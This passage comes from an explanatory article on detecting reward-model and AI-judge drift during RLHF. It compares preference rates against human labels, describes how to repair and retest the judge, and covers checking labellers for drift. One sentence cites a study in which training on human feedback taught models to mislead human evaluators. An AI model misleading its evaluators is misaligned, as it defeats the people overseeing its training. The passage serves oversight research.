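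If training uses a separate reward model, its choices on the same 300 pairs help locate the problem. Suppose that in round 3 it prefers the policy's answer in 82% of pairs, compared with 74% for the AI judge and 62% for people. Fresh AI labels could close the 8-point gap between the reward model and the judge, but closing the 12-point gap between the judge and people requires human labels on the new answers.

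The developer can use the 300 comparisons for this repair, for example to recalibrate the judge or correct the training loss, because the next check will use a new sample. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest training the new reward model on labels from all rounds and restarting the policy from the original model. Before training resumes, the repaired judge should pass a test on another 300 pairs from the policy on which the old judge failed. The round 2 policy would be too easy a test, since the old judge passed there. If the repaired judge fails, the developer can keep the round 2 policy and stop training.

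This check works only as long as people's judgements remain sound. Zhou cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead human evaluators. If people and the judge make the same mistake, the gap between them stays small. Letting labellers look up facts reduces this risk. The developer can detect changes in the labellers by having them relabel some pairs from the first round. If they now prefer the longer answer in 70% of those pairs instead of 58%, their standards have moved towards the judge's, and a shrinking gap is no longer evidence that the judge has improved.
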